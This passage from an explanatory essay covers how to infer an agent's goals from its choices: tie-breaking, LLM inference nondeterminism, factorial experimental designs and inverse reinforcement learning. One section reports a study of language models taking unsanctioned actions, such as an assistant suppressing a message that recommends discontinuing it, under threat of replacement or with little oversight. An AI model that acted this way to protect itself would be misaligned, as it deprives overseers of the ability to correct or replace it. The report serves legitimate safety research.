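Here $q$ is the probability of choosing a machine, $\sigma$ is the agent's uncertainty about that machine's average payout, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The observer can calculate $\sigma$ from the number of times the agent has played each machine, if it knows the agent's initial uncertainty and the noise in the payouts.

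Suppose two machines have $\sigma_1 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.2$. If the agent chooses machine 1 with probability 0.84, the estimated difference is about 0.30. Raising that probability by 0.0009 changes the estimate by only 0.001, but raising it by the same amount from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes the estimate from 0.93 to 1.12. Very different beliefs therefore produce almost the same behaviour once the agent has nearly stopped exploring. Petriconi and colleagues apply their method only to rounds where both probabilities are well above zero. Deterministic evaluation is the extreme case, where every probability is 0 or 1 and the formula gives no finite estimate.

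To estimate how likely an agent is to make each choice, an observer needs many choices made with the same beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues simulated agents that updated their beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, and estimated each choice's probability from its frequency within a batch. Larger batches gave better estimates but slowed the agent's learning. An experimenter who controls the program can avoid this trade-off by freezing a copy of the agent and running it repeatedly from the same point. Petriconi and colleagues tested the method only in simulations with four machines, and it still needs a good model of how the agent turns beliefs into choices.

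### Behaviour that greedy choice creates

When two actions have exactly the same value, a greedy agent must still take one, and many programs take whichever comes first in the list. In the two-door example, an agent that is 90% sure where the apple is should be indifferent between looking and opening a door, so it will either always visit the lamp or never visit it, depending on the order of the list. The experimenter can detect this by changing the order of the actions, or by recording every action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

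Arbitrary tie-breaking can also distort a comparison with optimal behaviour. Arghal and colleagues compared their maze agent with a reference policy that chooses equally often among equally good moves. One of their measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits, ranges from 0 when two sets of choice probabilities are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. On a square with two best moves, a greedy agent that always takes the same one scores 0.31, although that move is optimal.

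In a deterministic environment, a greedy agent without memory will also loop forever once it returns to a situation it has already been in, as the image classifier did when it kept repeating its first wrong guess. A loop that passes the lamp ten times is evidence of only one decision about the lamp. Arghal and colleagues ended each run of their main experiment after one and a half times the length of the shortest path, to filter out cases where the model was moving back and forth. Such a limit also cuts off an agent that makes a long detour on purpose, so the experimenter should check which happened.

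If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, a thousand runs from the same start are identical. The behaviour they show may not be typical. The agent might go past a lamp only because of where it started, and repeating the run can't reveal this. The useful sample size is the number of different starting points and layouts.

Greedy action selection can also make an agent fail if it relies on randomness. For example, an agent without memory might start at either end of a row of three squares, with an apple on the middle square and end squares that look identical to the agent. If it always moves right, it gets the apple from the left end but walks into the wall forever from the right end. If it moves left or right with equal probability, it reaches the apple from either end in two moves on average. If training leaves it with a 51% chance of moving right, greedy evaluation raises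 this to 100%. The agent then never reaches the apple from the right end, and an observer might conclude that it doesn't care about apples.

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) cites the standard result that when an agent sees the whole state, some optimal policy is both deterministic and memoryless. This isn't guaranteed when different states look the same to the agent, so the method in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) can also learn random policies. In a small example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the agent can't tell any of three states apart, and the best fixed policy chooses between two actions at random, taking one of them about 39% of the time.

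It is less clear how often random policies have an advantage in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experimental evidence that this advantage may not be general, and a proof that deterministic policies with enough memory of recent events can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy for a POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching maze where only memory helps. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. A deterministic agent without memory keeps repeating one path, so it earns about half the reward of an agent that uses memory to try both ends. Random turns fail too, because reaching either end takes an unbroken series of turns in the same direction.

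An experimenter can test for this problem by comparing how often the agent succeeds with and without noise. If it succeeds much less often when greedy, its randomness was helping it succeed, and the greedy runs are poor evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

### Chance in the environment

Making the agent deterministic doesn't make its environment deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal treat the two as separate layers: an agent may take the same action twice and get a different result because a web page has changed, a database has been updated or a service has timed out. An experimenter can prevent this variation by using saved copies of web pages, recorded tool outputs or a simulated environment.

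A noisy or greedy agent can be paired with a deterministic or random environment. With a noisy agent in a deterministic environment, any difference between runs comes from the agent or the computer running it. Arghal and colleagues used this arrangement, since every move in their mazes had a fixed result. With a greedy agent in a random environment, differences between runs come from the environment. The agent then encounters more situations than it would in a deterministic one, and a chance event may release it from a loop. But if it visits the lamp in only some runs, the experimenter must check whether it saw something different in those runs before concluding that its preference is weak.

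Fixing the environment's chance events does not remove the agent's uncertainty. If a program uses the same random seed to place the apple in every trial, the experimenter knows that the apple will always be on the left, but for a new agent that hasn't seen the earlier trials, both sides are still equally likely. An agent with memory across trials may learn the position and stop using the lamp. A fixed list of seeds that puts the apple on each side equally often, in an unpredictable order, makes the experiment repeatable without revealing the apple's position to the agent.

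### Why temperature zero is not enough for language models

A language model at temperature zero should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause to the way servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that starts with $10^{20}$, adds 0.1 and then subtracts $10^{20}$ gets 0, but if it subtracts first it gets 0.1.

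A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at different times. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one ranks first. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and *LLM-42* (2026) both attribute the variation to changing batches. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common alternative explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. It shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical results.

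To measure the effect, the company asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same.

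This fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for another system. Experimenters using a commercial model usually can't change the server's software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, replies still diverged, though rarely and at only a few token positions.

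To infer an agent's goals, the experimenter should compare its actions rather than its texts, because 80 different texts may all lead to the same action. Variation in its actions at temperature zero also doesn't measure how nearly tied those actions are, because the tie is between tokens, such as two ways to describe a birthplace, and a trivial early choice of words may change the model's subsequent reasoning.

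Even if the software is perfectly deterministic, temperature zero may not produce the model's most likely action, because it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model begins its reasoning in one of three ways. One has a probability of 40% and always leads to the lamp, while the other two have a probability of 30% each and always lead to the door. At temperature zero the model visits the lamp, although at temperature 1 it goes straight to the door 60% of the time.

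### Counting actions instead of reading token probabilities

A language model's token probabilities might seem to offer a shortcut, since they appear to show how strongly the model favours each action without any repeated runs. For a model that reasons before it answers, they can be very misleading. The probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid r, s)$$

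where $r$ is a possible piece of reasoning. The probability of the final token gives only $P(a \mid r, s)$ for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. If that reasoning ends by deciding to go right, the token for "right" will have a probability close to 1. In another run, the model may decide to go down and then be just as certain of "down".

Arghal and colleagues avoided token probabilities for this reason. They ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each grid at a temperature of 0.7 and counted how often the model made each move from each square. If it goes right in seven of ten visits to a square and down in three, the estimated probabilities are 70% and 30%, even if the final token has a probability above 99% in every run.

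Move counts give imprecise estimates when the model has visited a square only a few times. If the model moved right on seven of ten visits, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. A square on an unusual route may appear in just one run, and the estimate there will be 100% for whichever move the model made, which makes the model look more certain than it is. The counts also depend on the sampling temperature. Variation between runs isn't always a sign of doubt, because a model that knows the maze perfectly may still alternate between two equally short routes.

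### Greedy runs, fixed seeds and repeated samples

An experimenter can also leave the noise on and fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. These approaches answer different questions:

| Control | Effect on the noise | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy runs | Removes it, apart from numerical variation | Finding which action the agent ranks first | Near-ties look like firm preferences |
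| A fixed seed | Repeats the same random draws | Reproducing a particular run | That run may be unusual |
| Many sampled runs | Keeps it and measures its effects | Estimating how often the agent takes each action | Rare actions need many runs |

A fixed seed makes a run repeatable without making it less noisy. In the epsilon-greedy example, about 79% of seeds produce an episode with at least one non-greedy move, and rerunning one of those seeds reproduces the same moves every time. If the agent visits the lamp in ten reruns of one seed, the experimenter still has only one independent sample of its behaviour. With language models, a fixed seed makes a run repeatable only if everything else stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal list the model, its complete input, the method of choosing tokens and the numerical computation among the things the experimenter has to fix. LMSYS describes a system that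 controls the computation and accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat a run exactly even above temperature zero.

Seeds are more useful for comparing two versions of an environment. If the experimenter runs the opaque and glass-door versions with the same 200 seeds, both get the same random draws, so less of the difference between them is due to luck. The benefit fades once the agent takes a different action in one version, because the later draws then apply to different situations. For a language model this happens almost immediately, because the two versions have different prompts.

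Repeated sampling is the best choice when the experimenter wants to measure the strength of a preference or learn what an agent will do in ordinary use. For ordinary use, the temperature should match the one users will have. The experimenter needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs in 1% of runs, and a greedy test might never show it. Sampling also helps to interpret a greedy result. When an informed agent visits the lamp in every greedy run, a rate of 95% in sampled runs shows that it ranks the lamp clearly first. If the sampled rate is only 52%, the lamp and the door may be almost tied, and a small change in the layout or the prompt's wording could reverse the greedy result.

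## Combining controls in one experiment

If an agent keeps visiting the lamp in greedy runs after the experimenter tells it where the apple is, it may like the lamp, be following a habit or have missed the message. Disclosure alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the experimenter has to combine it with other controls and look at the whole pattern of choices.

### Four agents and five conditions

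This example has four agents. The plain apple-seeker wants only the apple. The enthusiast also wants the apple, but assigns a value of 3 to looking, whether or not it learns anything. The habitual looker goes to the lamp without weighing its options. The inattentive apple-seeker wants only the apple but never registers what the experimenter says about the apple's location, so it always thinks both doors are equally likely to lead to it.

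The experimenter varies whether the apple's location is hidden or revealed, whether the lamp's price is 1 or 6, and whether the agent chooses its door or a coin toss assigns it. The coin toss makes the lamp's information useless. In the table, the first number in each bracket is what looking first is worth to the agent, and the second is the payoff it expects if it doesn't look.

| Condition | Plain apple-seeker | Enthusiast | Habitual looker | Inattentive apple-seeker |
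|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, price 1 | Yes (9, 5) | Yes (12, 5) | Yes | Yes (9, 5) |
| Revealed, price 1 | No (9, 10) | Yes (12, 10) | Yes | Yes (9, 5) |
| Hidden, price 6 | No (4, 5) | Yes (7, 5) | Yes | No (4, 5) |
| Useless, price 1 | No (4, 5) | Yes (7, 5) | Yes | No (4, 5) |
| Revealed, price 6 | No (4, 10) | No (7, 10) | Yes | No (4, 5) |

As before, looking first is worth 10 minus the price if the agent chooses its door, and 5 minus the price if a coin toss assigns it. Not looking is worth 10 to an agent that chooses its door and knows where the apple is, and 5 otherwise. Looking is always worth 3 more to the enthusiast.

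Only the revealed condition at price 1 separates the plain apple-seeker from the inattentive one. Only the revealed condition at price 6 separates the enthusiast from the habitual looker, because the enthusiast won't give up 6 points for something it values at 3. The enthusiast and the inattentive apple-seeker behave the same way in both conditions, so the experimenter also needs either the hidden condition at price 6 or the useless condition. Three conditions are therefore enough to tell all four agents apart.

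All four agents look in the hidden condition at price 1, but the experimenter should still run that condition because it distinguishes the plain apple-seeker from an agent that had never noticed the lamp. Both would skip the lamp in the other four conditions.

An experiment that crosses its factors in this way is called a factorial design. Three factors with two settings each give eight combinations, and the table leaves out three that would not separate the four agents any further. In two of them, the door is assigned and the price is 6, and only the habitual looker looks, whether or not the location is revealed. In the third, the door is assigned, the location is revealed and the price is 1, and the choices are the same as in the useless condition above.

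The same five conditions also identify some agents that aren't in the table. An agent that doesn't care about the light but puts a value of 3 on learning the apple's location early looks in the first, third and fourth conditions. The risk-averse apple-seeker described earlier, which will pay up to 7.5 to avoid a gamble, looks only in the first and third. But an agent that values the light at more than 6 looks every time, like the habitual looker, so the experimenter would have to raise the price further to tell them apart. An apple-seeker that heard the message and thinks it is worthless behaves exactly like one that never heard it.

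### Updating on noisy choices

Real choices are noisy, so each condition only changes the probability that the agent looks. The illustrative numbers below use the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1$ and assume that the habitual looker looks 95% of the time.

| Condition | Plain apple-seeker | Enthusiast | Habitual looker | Inattentive apple-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, price 1 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 95% | 96.5% |
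| Revealed, price 1 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 95% | 96.5% |
| Hidden, price 6 | 15.5% | 78.7% | 95% | 15.5% |
| Useless, price 1 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 95% | 26.9% |
| Revealed, price 6 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95% | 15.5% |

Suppose the observer starts with a 25% probability for each agent and runs each condition once. The agent looks in the first two conditions and not in the other three. For the inattentive apple-seeker, the probability of this result is

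$$0.965 \times 0.965 \times 0.845 \times 0.731 \times 0.845 \approx 0.49$$

The corresponding figures are 0.16 for the plain apple-seeker, 0.02 for the enthusiast and 0.0001 for the habitual looker. Dividing each figure by the sum of all of them gives a probability of 73% that the agent is the inattentive apple-seeker, 24% the plain one and 3% the enthusiast.

If the observer repeated all five conditions and got the same results, the probability of the inattentive apple-seeker would rise from 73% to 90%. Repeating only the revealed condition at price 1 would raise it almost as much, to 88%, if the agent looked again, because the two leading candidates differ most in that condition. A manipulation check could raise it further. Suppose it finds the agent ignorant of the apple's location in 90% of runs with an agent that missed the message and 10% of runs with any other agent. One finding of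 ignorance after the original five runs would then raise the probability to 96%.

These results depend on the assumed noise. With $\beta = 2$, the original five choices would give 89% instead of 73%. The results also depend on the agent being one of the four. The choices of an agent that distrusts the message would add to the evidence for inattention, because the calculation doesn't include distrust as a separate possibility.

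### Keeping the comparison fair

The conditions should differ only in the factors the experimenter means to vary. If the price of 6 is a longer walk, the agent also has more chances to get lost, so it is better to deduct points and leave the lamp where it is. An agent with an assigned door should still have to walk the same distance to it as before. The hidden condition also needs the neutral message described earlier.

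The experimenter should randomise which condition each run gets and which door hides the apple. If the agent is a program, each run can use a fresh copy, but a person has to go through the conditions in some order. Someone who has just paid 6 for the lamp may think 1 is a bargain, so different people should get the conditions in different orders.

Manipulation checks have to cover every belief the design relies on. If an apple-seeker doesn't realise that a coin toss has assigned its door, it will pay for the lamp in the useless condition, and the experimenter will mistake it for the enthusiast. The experimenter should therefore check whether the agent understands the coin toss as well as whether it knows where the apple is.

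The number of runs needed depends on the condition. With the illustrative rates above, an experimenter using only the hidden condition at price 1 would need roughly 250 runs of each agent to have a good chance of telling the plain apple-seeker from the enthusiast. In the revealed condition at the same price, about ten runs of each would be enough.

The experimenter should also write down the predicted patterns before seeing any results. Five yes-or-no choices can form 32 patterns, and an inventive observer can later think of an agent to fit almost any of them. The experimenter should decide how to handle runs in which the agent fails a manipulation check before seeing the choices, too. Otherwise, it is easy to keep the runs that suit a favoured explanation and drop the rest.

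### Varying twelve factors at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute applied a design of this kind on a much larger scale. They studied what leads language models to act in ways that people haven't approved, and built 11 environments where a model could do so. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's workplace messages could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

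They varied twelve factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing goals of its own:

- whether the model had a stated goal;
- whether that goal conflicted with what the people wanted;
- whether the model was under threat, for example of replacement;
- whether people would review its actions;
- whether people could read its reasoning;
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything.

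The non-strategic factors included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. A program drew the setting of each factor independently for every run. The researchers registered their questions and planned analysis in advance, then collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

They then fitted a logistic regression, in which the probability of unsanctioned behaviour is

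$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}$$

Here $b$ is a baseline for each model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$ at its current setting. The effects add on the log-odds scale, where a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression explained, with most models between 30% and 70%. This share showed no clear trend with model capability. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, and instructions about misalignment and independence. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, although individual models varied a lot.

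Whether the unsanctioned action would work had only a small effect on the models' behaviour. This factor resembles the usefulness of the lamp's information, and an agent that acts for the sake of the outcome should respond to it. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the result as some evidence that models respond more to salient features of the story than to consequences. But they didn't measure whether the models believed the action would work. The stories often indicated whether it would through a subtle detail, such as a calendar entry showing that the user would soon meet the recipient of an unsent email, while conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs. A model that missed the detail would behave like one that didn't care whether the action would work, for the same reason that the inattentive apple-seeker can look like the enthusiast.

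Epistemic actions, such as asking for clarification, were a problem here too. In one environment, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counted as unsanctioned. The most recent Claude models in the study almost always sent it when there was no conflict of goals, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The researchers think this change may have a benign explanation, since a sharper conflict is a good reason to ask.

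The study also had to address what the researchers call circular analysis. Their first environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. Suppose an experimenter revises a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably become less common even if the threat had no effect, because the experimenter selected the other details to produce misbehaviour with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen settings and models, but they caution that the results may not carry over to more natural situations.

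### What changes in behaviour leave out

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changes in behaviour are more informative than absolute rates. A high rate of resistance to shutdown, for instance, may only show that researchers can manipulate a model into almost anything if they design the scenario to do so. The four agents show how far the argument goes. The next table converts their illustrative probabilities into log-odds:

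| Agent | Baseline (hidden, price 1) | Effect of revealing the location | Effect of raising the price to 6 | Effect of assigning the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple-seeker | 3.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −4.3 |
| Enthusiast | 6.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −4.3 |
| Habitual looker | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive apple-seeker | 3.3 | 0 | −5.0 | −4.3 |

The effects identify the habitual looker and the inattentive apple-seeker, but they are identical for the plain apple-seeker and the enthusiast, which use information in the same way. The enthusiast's liking for the light appears only in its higher baseline, so an experimenter also needs the absolute rate, preferably from a condition where the apple gives no reason to look.

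The regression also has no interaction terms, which would allow the effect of one factor to depend on another. For the plain apple-seeker, revealing the location lowers the log-odds of looking by 4.3 if it chooses its door, but makes no difference if its door is assigned. Adding the separate effects would predict that it looks in 0.5% of runs where the location is revealed and the door is assigned, but it looks in 27%.

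If a language model wanted to avoid replacement, the comparable interaction would be that the threat has more influence when the model's action could prevent the replacement. A regression without an interaction term can't detect this, but the researchers have published their transcripts, so others could look for it.

### What an experimenter can identify by choosing environments

The five conditions were chosen to separate agents that someone had already thought of. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask what an experimenter could learn without a list of candidate agents. They point out that some reward functions produce the same behaviour in every environment. For example, behaviour stays the same if reward is measured in cents instead of dollars, or if every state gets the same bonus. No experiment can separate these reward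 functions, and there is no need to. Other reward functions produce the same behaviour only in the environments tried so far, and a new environment can separate them.

An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can provably recover the reward function to any desired precision. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent.

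Suppose the best outcome is the apple, worth 10, the worst is an empty door, worth 0, and the light is worth 3. The agent prefers a 50% chance of the apple to the light, but prefers the light to a 25% chance. It takes the gamble at 37.5% and again at 31.25%, and takes the light at 28.1%. After five choices, the experimenter knows the light is worth between 2.81 and 3.13. One environment can test many states at once, so for $d$ states and a precision of $\varepsilon$, the number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

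Most experimenters have less control than this. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. The experimenter saw which way the agent would go from every square. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even with the best method they tried. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, it averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to make the reward identifiable, but its aim is to generalise to new tasks.

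These results assume that the agent acts optimally, that the observer knows how each environment works, that the agent plans with the same knowledge, and that its rewards stay the same throughout. The inattentive apple-seeker breaks the assumption of shared knowledge. In the revealed condition, it looks at a price of 1, so an observer who thinks the agent knows where the apple is will infer that the light is worth at least 1 to it. In the hidden condition, it doesn't look at a price of 6, which implies that the light is worth at most 1. The only value that fits both is exactly 1, at which the agent would have been indifferent each time. That coincidence should make the observer doubt the assumptions, whereas the revealed condition alone would have given no reason for doubt.

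### Predicting behaviour when the agent's world model is unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment without knowing how the agent thinks the world works. They assume only that the agent maximises a known reward according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

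In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI will now treat patients who take a separate drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment now works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI could have learned either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

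Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule an action out. It has a simple form if the reward lies between 0 and 1, the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, and the AI has no other information about the patient. Let $q$ be the share of the original patients who already had the fixed level of blood pressure, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average rewards of the two treatments among them. The AI is certain not to choose treatment 2 if

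$$q\,(m_1 - m_2) > 1 - q$$

If $q$ is 0.9 and treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.1, so the observer can rule out treatment 2. In the example, $q$ is 0.4, so no advantage would be large enough. The observer can rule out a treatment this way only if the new situation resembles more than half of the old cases.

By watching the agent in several environments, an observer can narrow the range of possible behaviour. But if the agent knows only that the environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't use its past behaviour to rule anything out. The same is true if the agent pursues a substitute for the known reward and the observer knows nothing about how closely the two are related.

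One reason to run the condition of interest instead of extrapolating to it is that extrapolation requires stronger assumptions. For example, an observer who has only watched an agent when the apples were hidden needs strong assumptions to predict what it will do when it knows where they are, but far fewer if they can show the agent the location and watch. However, an experimenter may be unable to reproduce the situation that matters most, or unwilling to because a mistake would be dangerous.

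### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An experimenter can estimate an agent's beliefs statistically instead of controlling them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use Bayes's rule to infer an agent's preferences, beliefs, choice noise and attitude to delay jointly from the same choices.

In one of their examples, someone looking for lunch takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or he may have wanted the café all along and taken the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. The walk is evidence that he likes noodles only if he believed the noodle shop was open. The method keeps both explanations and records how conclusions about his tastes and his beliefs depend on each other. When the researchers asked 40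 people to explain the same walk, the three most common kinds of explanation were the three that the model rated highest.

In another example, the agent chose a doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because the doughnut shop had been on its way and it might have given in to temptation. Of 50 people, 54% agreed, which is too close to half to show a clear majority. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 59% depends partly on the researchers' assumptions, and rises if the model starts with a lower probability that the agent is very erratic.

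An observer can treat the agent's competence as unknown too. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only a few steps ahead, carry out the partial plan, and then plan again. In one case, an agent wants a gem behind locked doors and wastes its only key on the nearest door, not realising that it should have collected two more keys first. The agent never reaches the gem, but the method still infers that the gem was its goal. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have trouble explaining the agent's use of the key.

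Joint inference can't distinguish between agents that behave alike in every condition the observer has seen. The plain and inattentive apple-seekers can be told apart only when someone reveals the location or it becomes known by chance.

Joint inference is the better choice when nobody can repeat the behaviour, or when intervening would be dangerous or would alert the agent to a test. It also suits cases with too many possible goals to design an experimental condition for every pair. Its conclusions are reliable only if its assumptions about noise, starting probabilities and possible explanations are sound. Evans and colleagues could include temptation because psychologists had already studied how people discount delayed rewards, but nobody has a comparable catalogue of how a new language model goes wrong.

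Control is preferable when the experimenter can easily rerun the agent, has a few specific rival explanations in mind, and can check that each change had the intended effect on the agent's belief. Control also works well with joint inference. The calculation with the four agents was a small joint inference, since its candidates differed in both what they knew and what they wanted. One extra run was so informative because the experimenter could choose the condition in which the two most likely candidates behaved most differently.
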